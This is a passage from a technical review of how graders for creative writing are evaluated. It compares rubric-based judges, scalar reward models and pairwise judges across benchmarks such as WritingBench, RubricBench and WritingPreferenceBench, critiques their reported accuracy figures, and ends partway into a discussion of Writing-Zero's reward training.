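To find out whether the scores match human judgment, Wu and colleagues took 300 queries covering all 100 kinds of writing. For each query, they picked two responses at random from different models. Five annotators with linguistics backgrounds compared the pairs and either chose the better response or called the two equal. The researchers tried three sorts of rubric: one fixed set of criteria for every query, a set designed by experts for each domain, and criteria written for each query. The first version of the paper gives these rates of agreement with the annotators:

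| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 69% | 65% | not tested |
| One set for each domain | 40% | 59% | not tested |
| Written for each query | 79% | 87% | 83% |

The main figures in the published version are 84% for per-prompt criteria and 67% and 58% for the two kinds of fixed criteria, so the finding hardly changed. With 300 queries, the margin of error on 87% is about four points, so the critic may be just as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

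The benefit of per-prompt criteria depends heavily on the judge. They added 22 points over the fixed set when Claude was the judge and 10 when ChatGPT was. The first version's introduction makes this hard to see because it compares the critic's 83% with Claude's 65% and 59%.

Rubrics designed by experts for each domain did worse than a single rubric for everything. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks within a domain. "Literature & Art", for example, includes poems, film reviews, game designs and scripts for event hosts. A criterion about character development is useless for most of those, while a general criterion such as clarity applies to all of them.

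### Why the figures are probably too high

The comparison between rubrics is more trustworthy than the level of agreement with human choices, because all the rubrics were tested on the same pairs and several features of the test raise agreement.

The two responses always came from different models, and some models write much better than others. On the published leaderboard, two models drawn at random differ by an average of 1.4 points out of 10. If the test pairs came from a similar mix of models, a grader could often predict the human choice just by recognising the stronger model. It can't do that in training, because one policy writes every draft.

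Many of the tasks also contain requirements that a judge can check. Of the 1,000 published queries, 498 involve requirements for format, 442 for style and 222 for length, and a query can involve more than one. If a query specifies a conference template and one response ignores it, a judge using a criterion about the template will usually pick the right response. This also explains part of the advantage over fixed rubrics, which can't mention the template. When a prompt has hardly any instructions, per-prompt criteria can't be as specific, and their advantage is probably smaller.

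Literature and art account for 183 of the published queries, so the overall figure mostly reflects other kinds of writing. If literary tasks made up a fifth of the test, 87% agreement overall could come from 70% on those tasks and 91% on everything else.

How researchers count ties can raise or lower the agreement rate. Suppose annotators call 20% of pairs equal, and a judge that never declares a tie picks the preferred response in 80% of the other pairs. The judge's agreement is 80% if the researchers drop the tied pairs, 84% if they accept either answer on those pairs, and 64% if they count the judge as wrong on all of them. ChatGPT's 40% agreement when using domain rubrics would be strange if every pair had only two possible answers, since random guessing would average 50%. It makes more sense if the rubrics often gave both responses the same average score and the researchers counted those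 ties as misses.

Wu and colleagues also mention consensus procedures that reduced variation among the annotators. These give cleaner labels, and a grader will usually agree more often with a consensus than with an individual reader. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' own narrative tastes still affect the result when both responses are fairly good. A competent policy mostly produces pairs in which both drafts are fairly good.

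As further evidence for their rubrics, Wu and colleagues used the critic to choose training data. It kept the higher-scoring half of 24,000 samples, and they fine-tuned small models on that half. In the first version of the paper, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B from 7.43 to 8.49 on WritingBench. But the same model reached 8.46 when it trained on all 24,000, so selecting the samples added only 0.03. The critic discarded half the data without lowering the score, though a random half might have worked just as well. And because the critic also graded the results, we can't tell from them whether a human reader would notice any difference.

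### Bad criteria or bad marking?

A rubric grader can pick the wrong text because its criteria are wrong or because it applies good criteria badly. The WritingBench test can't separate these causes, because a language model wrote all the per-prompt criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates them by giving the same judge different rubrics. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences, each with a human-written rubric.

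Annotators wrote those rubrics from the instruction, without seeing either response. Each has between 2 and 10 yes/no criteria, including some that the instruction only implies. For instance, an annotator might require rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly visitors. Two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

Each judge then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows the reduction in errors when the human rubric replaces the judge's own.

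| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 56% |

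A judge's own rubric helped a little in most cases, and the human rubric added a further 22 to 28 points. For most judges, better criteria eliminated about three fifths of the errors. The remaining errors came from both bad marking and pairs on which people might disagree. Better criteria eliminated only half the errors of GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge with a human rubric, which suggests that it also had more trouble with the marking.

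These percentages describe unusually hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions: the instruction was complex, the rejected response looked better on the surface, or model judges made several mistakes when reasoning about it. A rejected response could look better by being at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident. Judges swayed by these features can easily score below 50%. The third condition probably also widens the gap between human and machine rubrics, because it selects pairs that models had already reasoned about badly, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs.

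RubricBench also has no writing category. Its pairs cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Chat is the closest to writing. On chat pairs, the rubric method OpenRubric improved from 54.4% to 82.1% with human rubrics when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, and from 61.3% to 79.7% when DeepSeek-v3.2 was the judge. So the gap isn't confined to code and safety, but the 82.1% can't be taken as a figure for stories. Reviewers removed subjective criteria from the human rubrics, and in fiction those may be the criteria that decide which text people prefer. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that a list of yes/no checks may miss gradations of quality in creative writing.

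Some of the remaining errors are familiar from writing tasks. In one case, the human rubric required a screenplay and the name of a real quarterback from the National Football League (NFL). One response was a screenplay about an invented quarterback. The other named a real player, but in a college setting, and wasn't a screenplay. The judge marked both as failing the NFL requirement, then chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues class this as an error, but a plain average also lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. A developer who wants to make a requirement compulsory has to write that into the formula, for example by giving any draft that fails it a reward of zero.

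### What machine-written rubrics get wrong

In RubricBench, generating more criteria didn't fix a poor rubric. With rubrics sampled from the model, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it used, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Having the model revise its rubric made no consistent difference either. But two criteria picked at random from the human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

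Zhang and colleagues matched the machine rubrics against the human ones to see what the machine rubrics lacked. Five published methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these unmatched criteria "hallucinated", which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think it essential. Long lists also raise the rate. Most human rubrics have four to six criteria, so if a method writes 15 and each match uses a different human criterion, at least nine will go unmatched. But length doesn't fully explain the rate, since one method, RocketEval, wrote only 4.4 criteria on average and 54% of them still matched nothing.

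Unmatched criteria can distort a reward. OpenRubric generated an average of 15.4 criteria, of which 72.6% had no human counterpart. In a plain average, the roughly 11 criteria that the annotators didn't ask for would outweigh the four that they did. An unmatched criterion is harmless if every draft passes it, but if some drafts pass and others fail, it can change the ranking for reasons that people may not care about.

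Machine-written criteria are also more often strict about things the instruction doesn't require. Zhang and colleagues rated 574 human and 732 machine criteria on how necessary each was to the instruction and how rigidly it applied. The lowest necessity rating went to 17.9% of the machine criteria and 10.1% of the human ones, and 13.7% of the machine criteria were rigid without being necessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. Annotators tended to be stricter about what mattered more, but the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.13 for machine criteria, compared with 0.31 for human ones, so a model's emphatic wording is a poor guide to how much weight a criterion deserves.

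The omissions in a model-written rubric can be worse than the additions. One user asked what 120,000 would amount to in savings over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for noticing this and asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the calculation instead, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%. Similarly, if a user requests a press release without giving a launch date, a criterion that requires a specific date would reward a draft for making one up.

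CheckEval recovered more of the human criteria than any other method, though it still missed 46% of them. It starts with broad criteria chosen by people and has a model expand them, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is why it did best. This is a practical compromise for a developer with thousands of prompts, because people can write general standards for product descriptions or obituaries once, and a model can adapt them to each prompt.

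In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators independently compared pairs of popular science articles, film reviews, essays and stories, and explained their assessments. Gemini 3 Flash then turned their comments into a checklist by merging similar points, dropping overly general ones and resolving conflicts. Merging and dropping comments is reasonable when they are repetitive or too vague to use, but resolving conflicts is harder to justify. If one reader likes a narrator's coldness and another finds it off-putting, both comments accurately report the readers' tastes, and a checklist that keeps only one treats that reader's preference as a general rule.

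### One prompt that the criteria can't settle, and one that they can

In another RubricBench case, two responses about drinking enough water both met every criterion in the human rubric. The judge still had to choose, so it used a consideration outside the rubric and called one response "marginally superior". Averaging the criterion scores would have produced a tie. Such ties are likely to be common in fiction.

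Suppose a prompt asks for a 600-word story about two sisters clearing out their late mother's kitchen. In story A, they quarrel over a casserole dish, find a letter from their mother at the back of a drawer, and cry together. In story B, they find a tub of soup in the freezer, dated in their mother's handwriting a week before she died. They argue about whether to eat it or keep it, until one of them notices that the other has already unplugged the freezer. A language model has written five criteria, and the marks are:

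| Criterion | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the sisters and the kitchen | 9 | 9 |
| Gives each sister a distinct voice | 8 | 8 |
| Uses concrete household detail | 8 | 8 |
| Builds tension between the sisters | 8 | 8 |
| Ends with feeling and no stated moral | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **8.2** | **8.2** |

Suppose also that readers clearly prefer B. Each mark is defensible. Both stories contain household detail, and the third criterion gives the same credit for a casserole dish as for the soup. But the letter in the drawer is a stock device, while the soup gives the sisters something they can't both keep and use. B's ending also changes what the argument was about.

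If the rubric had included "avoids stock devices", B would have won. Adding that criterion would improve the rubric, but only for pairs that differ in their use of stock devices. The next two stories might differ in comic timing or in how much they leave out. Nobody could have written a criterion specific enough to reward the soup before the story existed, and applying it to other stories would penalise every good one without soup.

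The score bands don't do much to separate competent stories. Wu and colleagues give the model that writes the criteria a template in which a 7 or 8 means "generally strong but with minor shortcomings". That describes nearly any competent story, so competent stories cluster at those scores.

In training, noise in a judge's marks can break a tie and give the policy a misleading signal, which is worse than none. The published version of WritingBench runs its judges at a temperature of 1.0, so the same judge can give a story different marks on different runs. If one of story B's marks comes out as 7, B's average drops to 8.0. In a group of just these two stories, GRPO then reinforces A, and the policy learns to write about letters in drawers more often.

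Suppose a company wants an email telling its customers that the monthly price will rise from $12 to $15 on 1 March, that annual subscribers keep the old price until they renew, and that anyone can cancel without a fee before the change. The email must be under 120 words. Draft A is friendly and opens with thanks and a list of new features, but it runs to 170 words and doesn't mention annual subscribers. Draft B is plain and runs to 95 words.

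| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both prices and the date | Pass | Pass |
| Explains the exception for annual subscribers | Fail | Pass |
| Explains how to cancel without a fee | Pass | Pass |
| Mentions the price rise in the first sentence | Fail | Pass |
| Is under 120 words | Fail | Pass |
| **Criteria passed** | **2** | **5** |

Here the criteria are enough to choose between the emails, because the company's instructions already contain most of what makes the email good. The fourth criterion isn't in the prompt, but it follows from the purpose of the message. The company should send B, because annual subscribers who received A would think their price was about to go up, but a reader in a hurry might prefer A for its tone. In a case like this, a careful rubric may be a better guide than a quick human preference.

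The word limit is the one criterion that a language model shouldn't grade. One of WritingBench's difficult cases asks for four advertising lines for a pet grooming salon, each with its own word range. Gemini 1.5 Pro made all four too short, including a six-word main slogan when the query asked for 10 to 15 words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading is less precise when each section has its own limit, and suggest combining it with rule-based checks. A script that counts words would catch all four errors with very little computation.

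## Which grader is more accurate when both judge the same pairs?

Neither kind has a clear lead. On 1,200 English pairs of machine-written texts, the best scalar reward model picked the text that experts preferred 62.6% of the time and the best rubric grader 63.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Their developers trained both on general preferences rather than judgments of writing, and two language models not trained as graders beat them. The higher figures cited earlier, 78% for a scalar model and 83% for a rubric grader, come from different tests, so they don't show which kind is more accurate.

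### Why 78% and 83% don't compare

The 78% and 83% figures come from two tests that have very little in common. The first figure is for the scalar model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes, and the second is for the critic that Wu and colleagues trained to mark responses on WritingBench.

| | LitBench (78%) | WritingBench (83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Two stories by people | Two responses by different language models |
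| Kind of writing | Short fiction | 100 kinds, from patents to poems |
| Readers | Reddit voters, pooled | Five annotators with linguistics backgrounds |
| Size of the gap | Winner leads by at least 25% of its votes | Whatever two random models produce |
| Ties | None | Annotators could call a pair equal |
| Test pairs | 2,480 | 300 |

Some of these differences probably favour the critic, since responses from different models are often easy to tell apart. But the scalar model also had an advantage, because it had been trained on votes from the same forum, while the critic had been given none of its annotators' choices.

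A judge's accuracy can differ by far more than five points from one test to another. In *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), six untrained judges scored between 63% and 73% on LitBench and between 90% and 98% on Blessing, a dataset of short messages of good wishes. Their ranking also changed, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet falling from first on LitBench to last on Blessing and GPT-4.1 Mini rising from last to second. So no fixed correction for difficulty would put the 78% and the 83% on one scale.

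WQRM, the model trained on professional edits, agreed with writers far more often when its scores for the two texts were far apart, so its overall accuracy depends on how many close pairs the test includes.

### The limit that readers set

A grader's measured accuracy depends partly on how much readers disagree and how many of them judge each pair. Suppose 65% of readers prefer story A to story B. A perfect grader picks A, but it agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 65% of the time. If the test takes the majority choice of three random readers as the right answer, the same grader is right 72% of the time, because two or more of the three will sometimes prefer B. With eleven readers, it is right 85% of the time.

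When the test compares a grader with individual readers, the highest possible accuracy is

ceiling = average, over all pairs, of the share of readers who prefer the more popular text

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports one of the few figures that can be used to estimate how closely a grader could match human annotators. Three professional annotators compared a small language model's outputs from before and after training, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each annotator had to choose one of two texts, they split two to one on the other 29.2%. A grader can match all three annotators on a unanimous pair but at most two on a split pair, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 0.708 + 0.292 × ⅔, or about 90%. Two annotators would agree with each other on about 81% of comparisons on average.

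A grader that scored 81% on those pairs would therefore match an annotator about as often as another annotator does. But these pairs may have been easier than most. The annotators preferred the trained model's output 70.5% of the time, so a grader that always picked that model would have scored 70.5%. Annotators probably agree less often on two drafts from the same policy, which are usually closer in quality.

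LitBench's ceiling is harder to estimate. Pooling votes removes much of the disagreement between individuals, but not every Reddit voter reads both stories, and votes depend on things other than the text. Without knowing the ceiling for each test, we can't tell whether 78% on one is closer to its ceiling than 83% on the other.

### 1,800 pairs with the obvious faults removed

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, the most useful shared set of pairs so far for comparing the graders. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, covering 51 categories of writing in eight genres. It is meant to test whether graders can recognise creativity, style and emotional effect when neither text has an obvious mistake.

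Two creative writing instructors outlined the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full queries, which the instructors revised. One query is for a modern poem about a broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen, with faded stickers and an old shopping list on its door. The poem must open with the refrigerator's sound, smell and appearance. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each query. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

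Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3:

- 3: creative and good enough to publish.
- 2: competent and complete, but predictable.
- 1: formulaic, following a rigid template.
- 0: fundamentally flawed or off-topic.

Ying and colleagues accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and no confounding factor, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference. The resulting score gaps are wide, with preferred English texts averaging 2.91 and rejected ones 1.60. Nearly every preferred English text therefore got the top score.

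The control for length was weak. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, but the medians also differ, at about 962 and 792. Ying and colleagues call the pairs length-matched but don't report how often the preferred text was the longer one. A grader biased towards longer texts could score above 50% on the English pairs without recognising any of the qualities the test is meant to measure.

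The annotators also scored responses against written guidelines rather than giving spontaneous preferences. The guidelines included general criteria and standards for each genre, such as stage directions, sound effects and props for scripts. A rubric grader with the same guidelines might have an advantage over a model trained on casual readers' choices. Since one annotator in three could dissent on any pair, the highest possible agreement with an individual annotator may be well below 100%. Ying and colleagues measured agreement during the annotators' training but give no figure for the finished pairs.

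### Does the 81.8% hold up?

Ying and colleagues tested four scalar models, three generative reward models that reason before they choose, and 14 language models that had not been trained as judges. The scalar models averaged 52.7% accuracy and the untrained judges 53.9%, while the best generative model reached 81.8%. The researchers conclude from this that predicting preferences about writing may require written reasoning.

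The comparison sets the average of one group against the best result of another. All three generative models belong to a family called RM-R1, and their scores vary widely:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| **Average** | **67.0%** | **62.1%** |

All three generative models reason before choosing, so reasoning can't explain a 25-point difference between two of them. The best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, matching the second-best generative model. With 1,200 pairs, that is almost nine standard errors above 50%, although Ying and colleagues call the scalar models statistically indistinguishable from chance. The model's advantage over chance disappears only when its score is averaged with those of models that scored below 50%.

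Reasoning didn't help the untrained judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at its high reasoning setting, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%.

The scalar models were also a poor selection for this purpose because, unlike the LitBench model and WQRM, none had been trained specifically on writing preferences. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, and the other three are general-purpose. The 52.7% therefore shows how badly ordinary reward models transfer to creative writing, but it is little evidence of what a scalar model could learn from suitable data.

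Two rows of the results look like a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general model almost four times its size, have the same English score in seven of eight genres, and the same average. In the eighth genre, they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Both rows are still in the version of the paper dated 29 January 2026. If one of the two averages should be 60%, the mean for scalar models would rise only from 52.7% to 54.4%, so the apparent error doesn't affect the main conclusion much, but it does make the rest of the table less trustworthy.

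Many of the scores for individual genres are based on very few pairs. The English script scores are consistent with 23 pairs, so a score of 21.7% means 5 correct, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 42%. The Chinese poetry scores are consistent with 11 pairs, so AceMath's 18.2% means 2 correct, with an interval from 5% to 48%. Ying and colleagues treat such scores as evidence that graders fail catastrophically in some genres. They may be right, as 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on the English scripts. But all the judges saw the same 23 pairs, so a handful of unusual labels would lower every judge's score.

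The row with the 81.8% also lists a score of 85.9% on English scripts. A single run could not produce that score, because 19 correct out of 23 is 82.6% and 20 is 87.0%. It could be an average over several runs or a typing error.

A much bigger problem is that *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark, 22 points below the original paper's figure. On non-fiction, it reports 53.9%, compared with 91.4% in the original. Sampling error can't explain a 22-point gap between two runs on the same pairs. Xu and colleagues' setup doesn't seem to be at fault in general, since their 57.4% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is close to the original 56.8%.

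The order of the texts might account for part of the gap, as might different prompts or settings. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order changed this model's accuracy on general benchmarks by up to 12 points, though usually by less than 8. Until someone reproduces the 81.8%, it's a weak basis for choosing a type of grader. If it is replaced with 59.8%, the three RM-R1 models average about 60% in English.

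Results on other writing pairs don't show an advantage for RM-R1 either. In tests by Li and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model scored 65.1% on LitBench and 58.9% on the crowd-judged LM Arena pairs. UltraRM-13B, a general scalar model of similar size, scored 69.8% and 59.1%.

### Training a rubric writer on preferences

Xu and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate Rubric-ARM, a grader that combines the two approaches compared here. It has two parts, each built on Qwen3-8B. A rubric writer reads the prompt and lists criteria, and a judge reads the prompt, the criteria and both responses, comments on each criterion and picks a winner. The criteria look like any other per-prompt rubric, but the system learns which rubrics to write from human preferences.

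Training has two stages. Both parts first learn to imitate rubrics and judgments generated by language models for public preference datasets. Then they take turns at reinforcement learning:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed and produces one rubric for each preference pair. The judge earns a reward of 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for covering every criterion in the required format.
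2. The judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to pick the preferred response, and 0 if not.
3. The cycle repeats, three times in all.

The judge goes first because a rubric writer can't learn much from an unreliable judge. Xu and colleagues support this with a calculation of the noise in each update. Let p be the probability that the judge is right when it uses a given rubric, and let u be the direction in which training would push the rubric writer. The variance of the rubric writer's update is

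variance = average of p(1 − p)‖u‖² + variance of (p × u)

The p(1 − p) term reflects the judge's uncertainty about the verdict, and the judge's own training has a similar term. The variance of p × u comes from differences in success rate between rubrics, so fixing the rubric while the judge trains removes it. The proof that the rubric writer's updates are noisier overall depends on an assumption about how large they are relative to the judge's, so the experiment is better evidence. Reversing the training order lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%.

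A rubric earns a reward in this system if it leads this particular judge to the right answer, so it may not accurately describe what people want. A criterion about "vivid language" might work because the judge applies it to texts that people liked for other reasons. The rubrics are easy to read, but a developer still has to check whether the criteria would make sense to the readers who supplied the preferences.

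These criteria are also less specific than WritingBench's. Xu and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to turn anything specific to the topic into a universal principle. A rubric for the refrigerator poem could require sensory detail at the start, but it wouldn't normally mention the stickers or the shopping list. It is an open question whether more specific criteria would raise accuracy on these pairs.

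Rubric-RM, an earlier system with the same two parts, was trained only by imitation. On WritingPreferenceBench, Xu and colleagues report 60.3% for Rubric-RM and 63.2% for Rubric-ARM. The 60.3% looks wrong, because Rubric-RM scored between 57.9% and 58.5% in each of the five large genres, and the other three have too few pairs to raise the average by two points. Its genre scores average about 58%, so reinforcement learning on preferences may have added closer to five points than three.

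### The English results side by side

Xu and colleagues' scores for Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM are consistent with the number of English pairs in each genre, so they can be compared with Ying and colleagues' English scores.

| Grader | Kind | Accuracy on English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Untrained pairwise judge | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained pairwise judge | 65.7% |
| Rubric-ARM | Per-prompt rubric, trained on preferences | 63.2% |
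| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative, reasons first | 62.5% |
| Rubric-RM | Per-prompt rubric, trained by imitation | 60.3% reported, about 58% from its genre scores |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, reasons first | 59.8% or 81.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8%, possibly a copying error |

The table in Xu and colleagues' paper makes the rubric graders look better than they do here. Its only scalar models are the two from Skywork, which Rubric-ARM beats by at least ten points. It omits RM-Mistral-7B and the two untrained judges that beat Rubric-ARM. Every score in the 60s has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the graders from Rubric-ARM down to RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B are effectively tied.

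The results are much lower than the 79% to 87% from WritingBench, probably in part because the filter had already removed responses that clearly violated the prompt. Those responses are the easiest to catch with a rubric.

### The same judge, with and without a rubric

Rubric-ARM and RM-Mistral-7B differ in many ways, including their underlying models and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the criteria. Giving one judge the same pairs with and without a rubric does. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders.

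| Judge | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasons first | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, answers at once | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% |

The rubric made almost no difference except to GPT-5.2, which judged 12 more of the 263 pairs correctly with it, a gain that could be chance. Chen and colleagues describe the rubrics as task-specific, which could mean one for the whole dataset rather than one for each prompt, so this may not test criteria tailored to each prompt. On a set of Chinese research reports, the same judges gained 11 to 31 points from a rubric. Reports have to include particular content, and a list of criteria helps a judge check that they do.

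Criteria can also make a judge worse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares sections of real academic papers with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. A language model that simply picked the better text preferred the AI version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the setup. When a judge scored the texts against a rubric written by a language model, the AI version won every time.

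If the expert's section is always better, the pairwise judge was right 15% to 37% of the time and the rubric grader was never right. That is a strong assumption, because nobody in this comparison recorded which version readers preferred. Still, it's hard to believe that experts never wrote the better section. More likely, the rubric rewarded features that language models reliably supply, such as complete coverage and tidy structure. The researchers then revised the rubrics using a training set of expert-written sections, and the new rubrics ranked the experts higher on papers outside that set. But the revised criteria might just detect human authorship, as the first version of StoryReward seems to have done.

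Outside writing, rubrics look better. On RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that scalar models scored 47% to 50% and rubric-based judges about 58%.

### What a fair test would need

*UniCreative* comes close to comparing the two graders on the same pairs. Wei and colleagues trained a pairwise judge mostly on LitBench's roughly 43,000 training pairs, with another 6,000 from Blessing. For each prompt, the judge first writes a list of criteria without seeing the responses. The list might include "plot twist" and "atmosphere" for a scary story, or "warmth" and "conciseness" for a greeting card. The judge then reads both responses and picks the better one.

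This judge, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 80.7% on LitBench, compared with 78% for the scalar model from Fein and colleagues. The labels were probably Reddit votes, because the scores listed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 are the same as those that Fein and colleagues measured against the votes. However, the caption describes the results as agreement with proprietary judges, in which case they would measure how well one model imitates others.

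The lead of 2.7 points is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but it may not come from the criteria. Qwen3-8B scored 68.8% before training, whereas the Llama model behind the scalar grader scored 58%. Wei and colleagues compare their judge with its untrained version, which shows the combined effect of training and criteria. Comparing it with a version trained on the same pairs without criteria would show what the criteria add.

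The result suggests that using explicit criteria need not reduce accuracy, even though written reasoning did when Fein and colleagues tried it. Wei and colleagues' judge writes its criteria before it receives the texts and then gives its verdict directly, so no written reasoning about the texts can lead it to the wrong choice.

Training data seems to affect accuracy more than whether the grader is a scalar model or a rubric grader. Wei and colleagues reached 79.6% on LitBench using Qwen3-4B as the base, while Li and colleagues reached 65.7% with the same base and a training mixture that included LitBench among many sources. Their methods also differ, but the 14-point gap is far larger than any reliable difference between scalar models and rubric graders on the same pairs.

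A fair test would compare a scalar model trained on writing preferences with a strong per-prompt rubric grader, both built on the same base model. Adding a third grader that picks the better text without a rubric or special training would show how much accuracy each approach adds. The pairs should be new, and the same policy should write both texts in each pair. Reporting the accuracy of always choosing the longer text would also help.

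Several readers from the intended audience should judge every pair. Researchers can then calculate the highest accuracy that the readers' disagreements allow, and report accuracy separately for pairs with close votes and pairs with lopsided ones. If the scalar model was trained on those readers' earlier choices, whoever writes the rubrics should see the same choices. Otherwise the test would measure the value of the preference data as much as the design of the grader.

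If one grader is right and the other wrong on 35% of pairs, the test would need about 1,100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. For a three-point difference, it would need about 3,000, which is more than the LitBench test set contains.

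## Can a less accurate reward model train a better writer?

A less accurate reward model can probably train a better writer, but the evidence from the main example in writing is weaker than its scores suggest. *Writing-Zero* trained one base model against two reward models. One reward model agreed with people more often than the other, but the policy trained against it produced largely unreadable text. The policy trained against the less accurate one was a much better writer, according to an in-house test. However, the two runs differed in more than their reward models, and when people compared the writers from a second pair of runs, they rated most of the responses equal.

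### How the less accurate model learned to judge

The less accurate reward model is the pairwise generative one described earlier, which writes criteria and a critique before scoring both responses from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues built it from Qwen3-32B-Base in three steps:

1. They scored 30,000 in-house pairs of Chinese writing with a scalar reward model and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and led by a wide margin.
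2. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. It favoured the human choice both times on 500 of them, and the base model learned to imitate those critiques.
3. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the preferred text got the higher score.

In the third step, the model earned −1 for a wrong verdict. A correct verdict earned 1 if the preferred text led by at least two points, and half the lead otherwise. For example, scoring the preferred text 7.5 and the other 7.0 earned 0.25. This pushed the model to give clearly different scores to texts that differ only slightly.

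After the imitation step, the model tended to favour the second text, whereas Claude had tended to favour the first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so reinforcement learning gradually brought the share of verdicts for the first text to about 50%. The share still swung from batch to batch, so Jia and colleagues gave more weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the model was choosing less often. If the model chose the second text in 60% of a batch, correct choices of the first text counted 1.2 times and correct choices of the second 0.8 times. The swings got smaller, but an even split doesn't show that individual verdicts would stay the same if the texts were swapped, because a model that always chose the first text on half the prompts and the second on the rest would also average 50%.

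Training ended early because collecting a full batch took too long. The method skipped any pair that the model judged correctly every time or wrongly every time, since such pairs provide no training signal, and eventually it was skipping more than 95% of pairs. Accuracy hadn't clearly levelled off by then, so more training might have improved the model.

### Rewards from a randomly chosen rival

Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) compares each draft with a randomly chosen reference and gives it a reward of +1 or −1. The policy writes 16 drafts for each prompt, and BRPO uses the rewards directly as the advantages, omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

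A draft's reward depends partly on which draft happens to be the reference. With a perfectly consistent judge, the best of the 16 always beats the reference and the worst always loses, but the eighth-best beats eight possible references and loses to seven. Over many prompts, this luck averages out and better drafts get higher rewards. The method also needs only 15 comparisons, while comparing every draft with every other would take 120.

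If the reference is very good or very bad, nearly all the rewards are the same. BRPO drops a group when the absolute value of the sum of its rewards exceeds 0.6 times the number of drafts. If the reference itself counts as zero, BRPO keeps a group of 16 when between 3 and 12 of the other 15 drafts beat the reference. With a perfectly consistent judge, it would drop six in every 16 groups.

Jia and colleagues considered using the best draft from an earlier round as the reference, but decided against it because the policy would soon write better drafts.

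### Better at judging, worse at teaching

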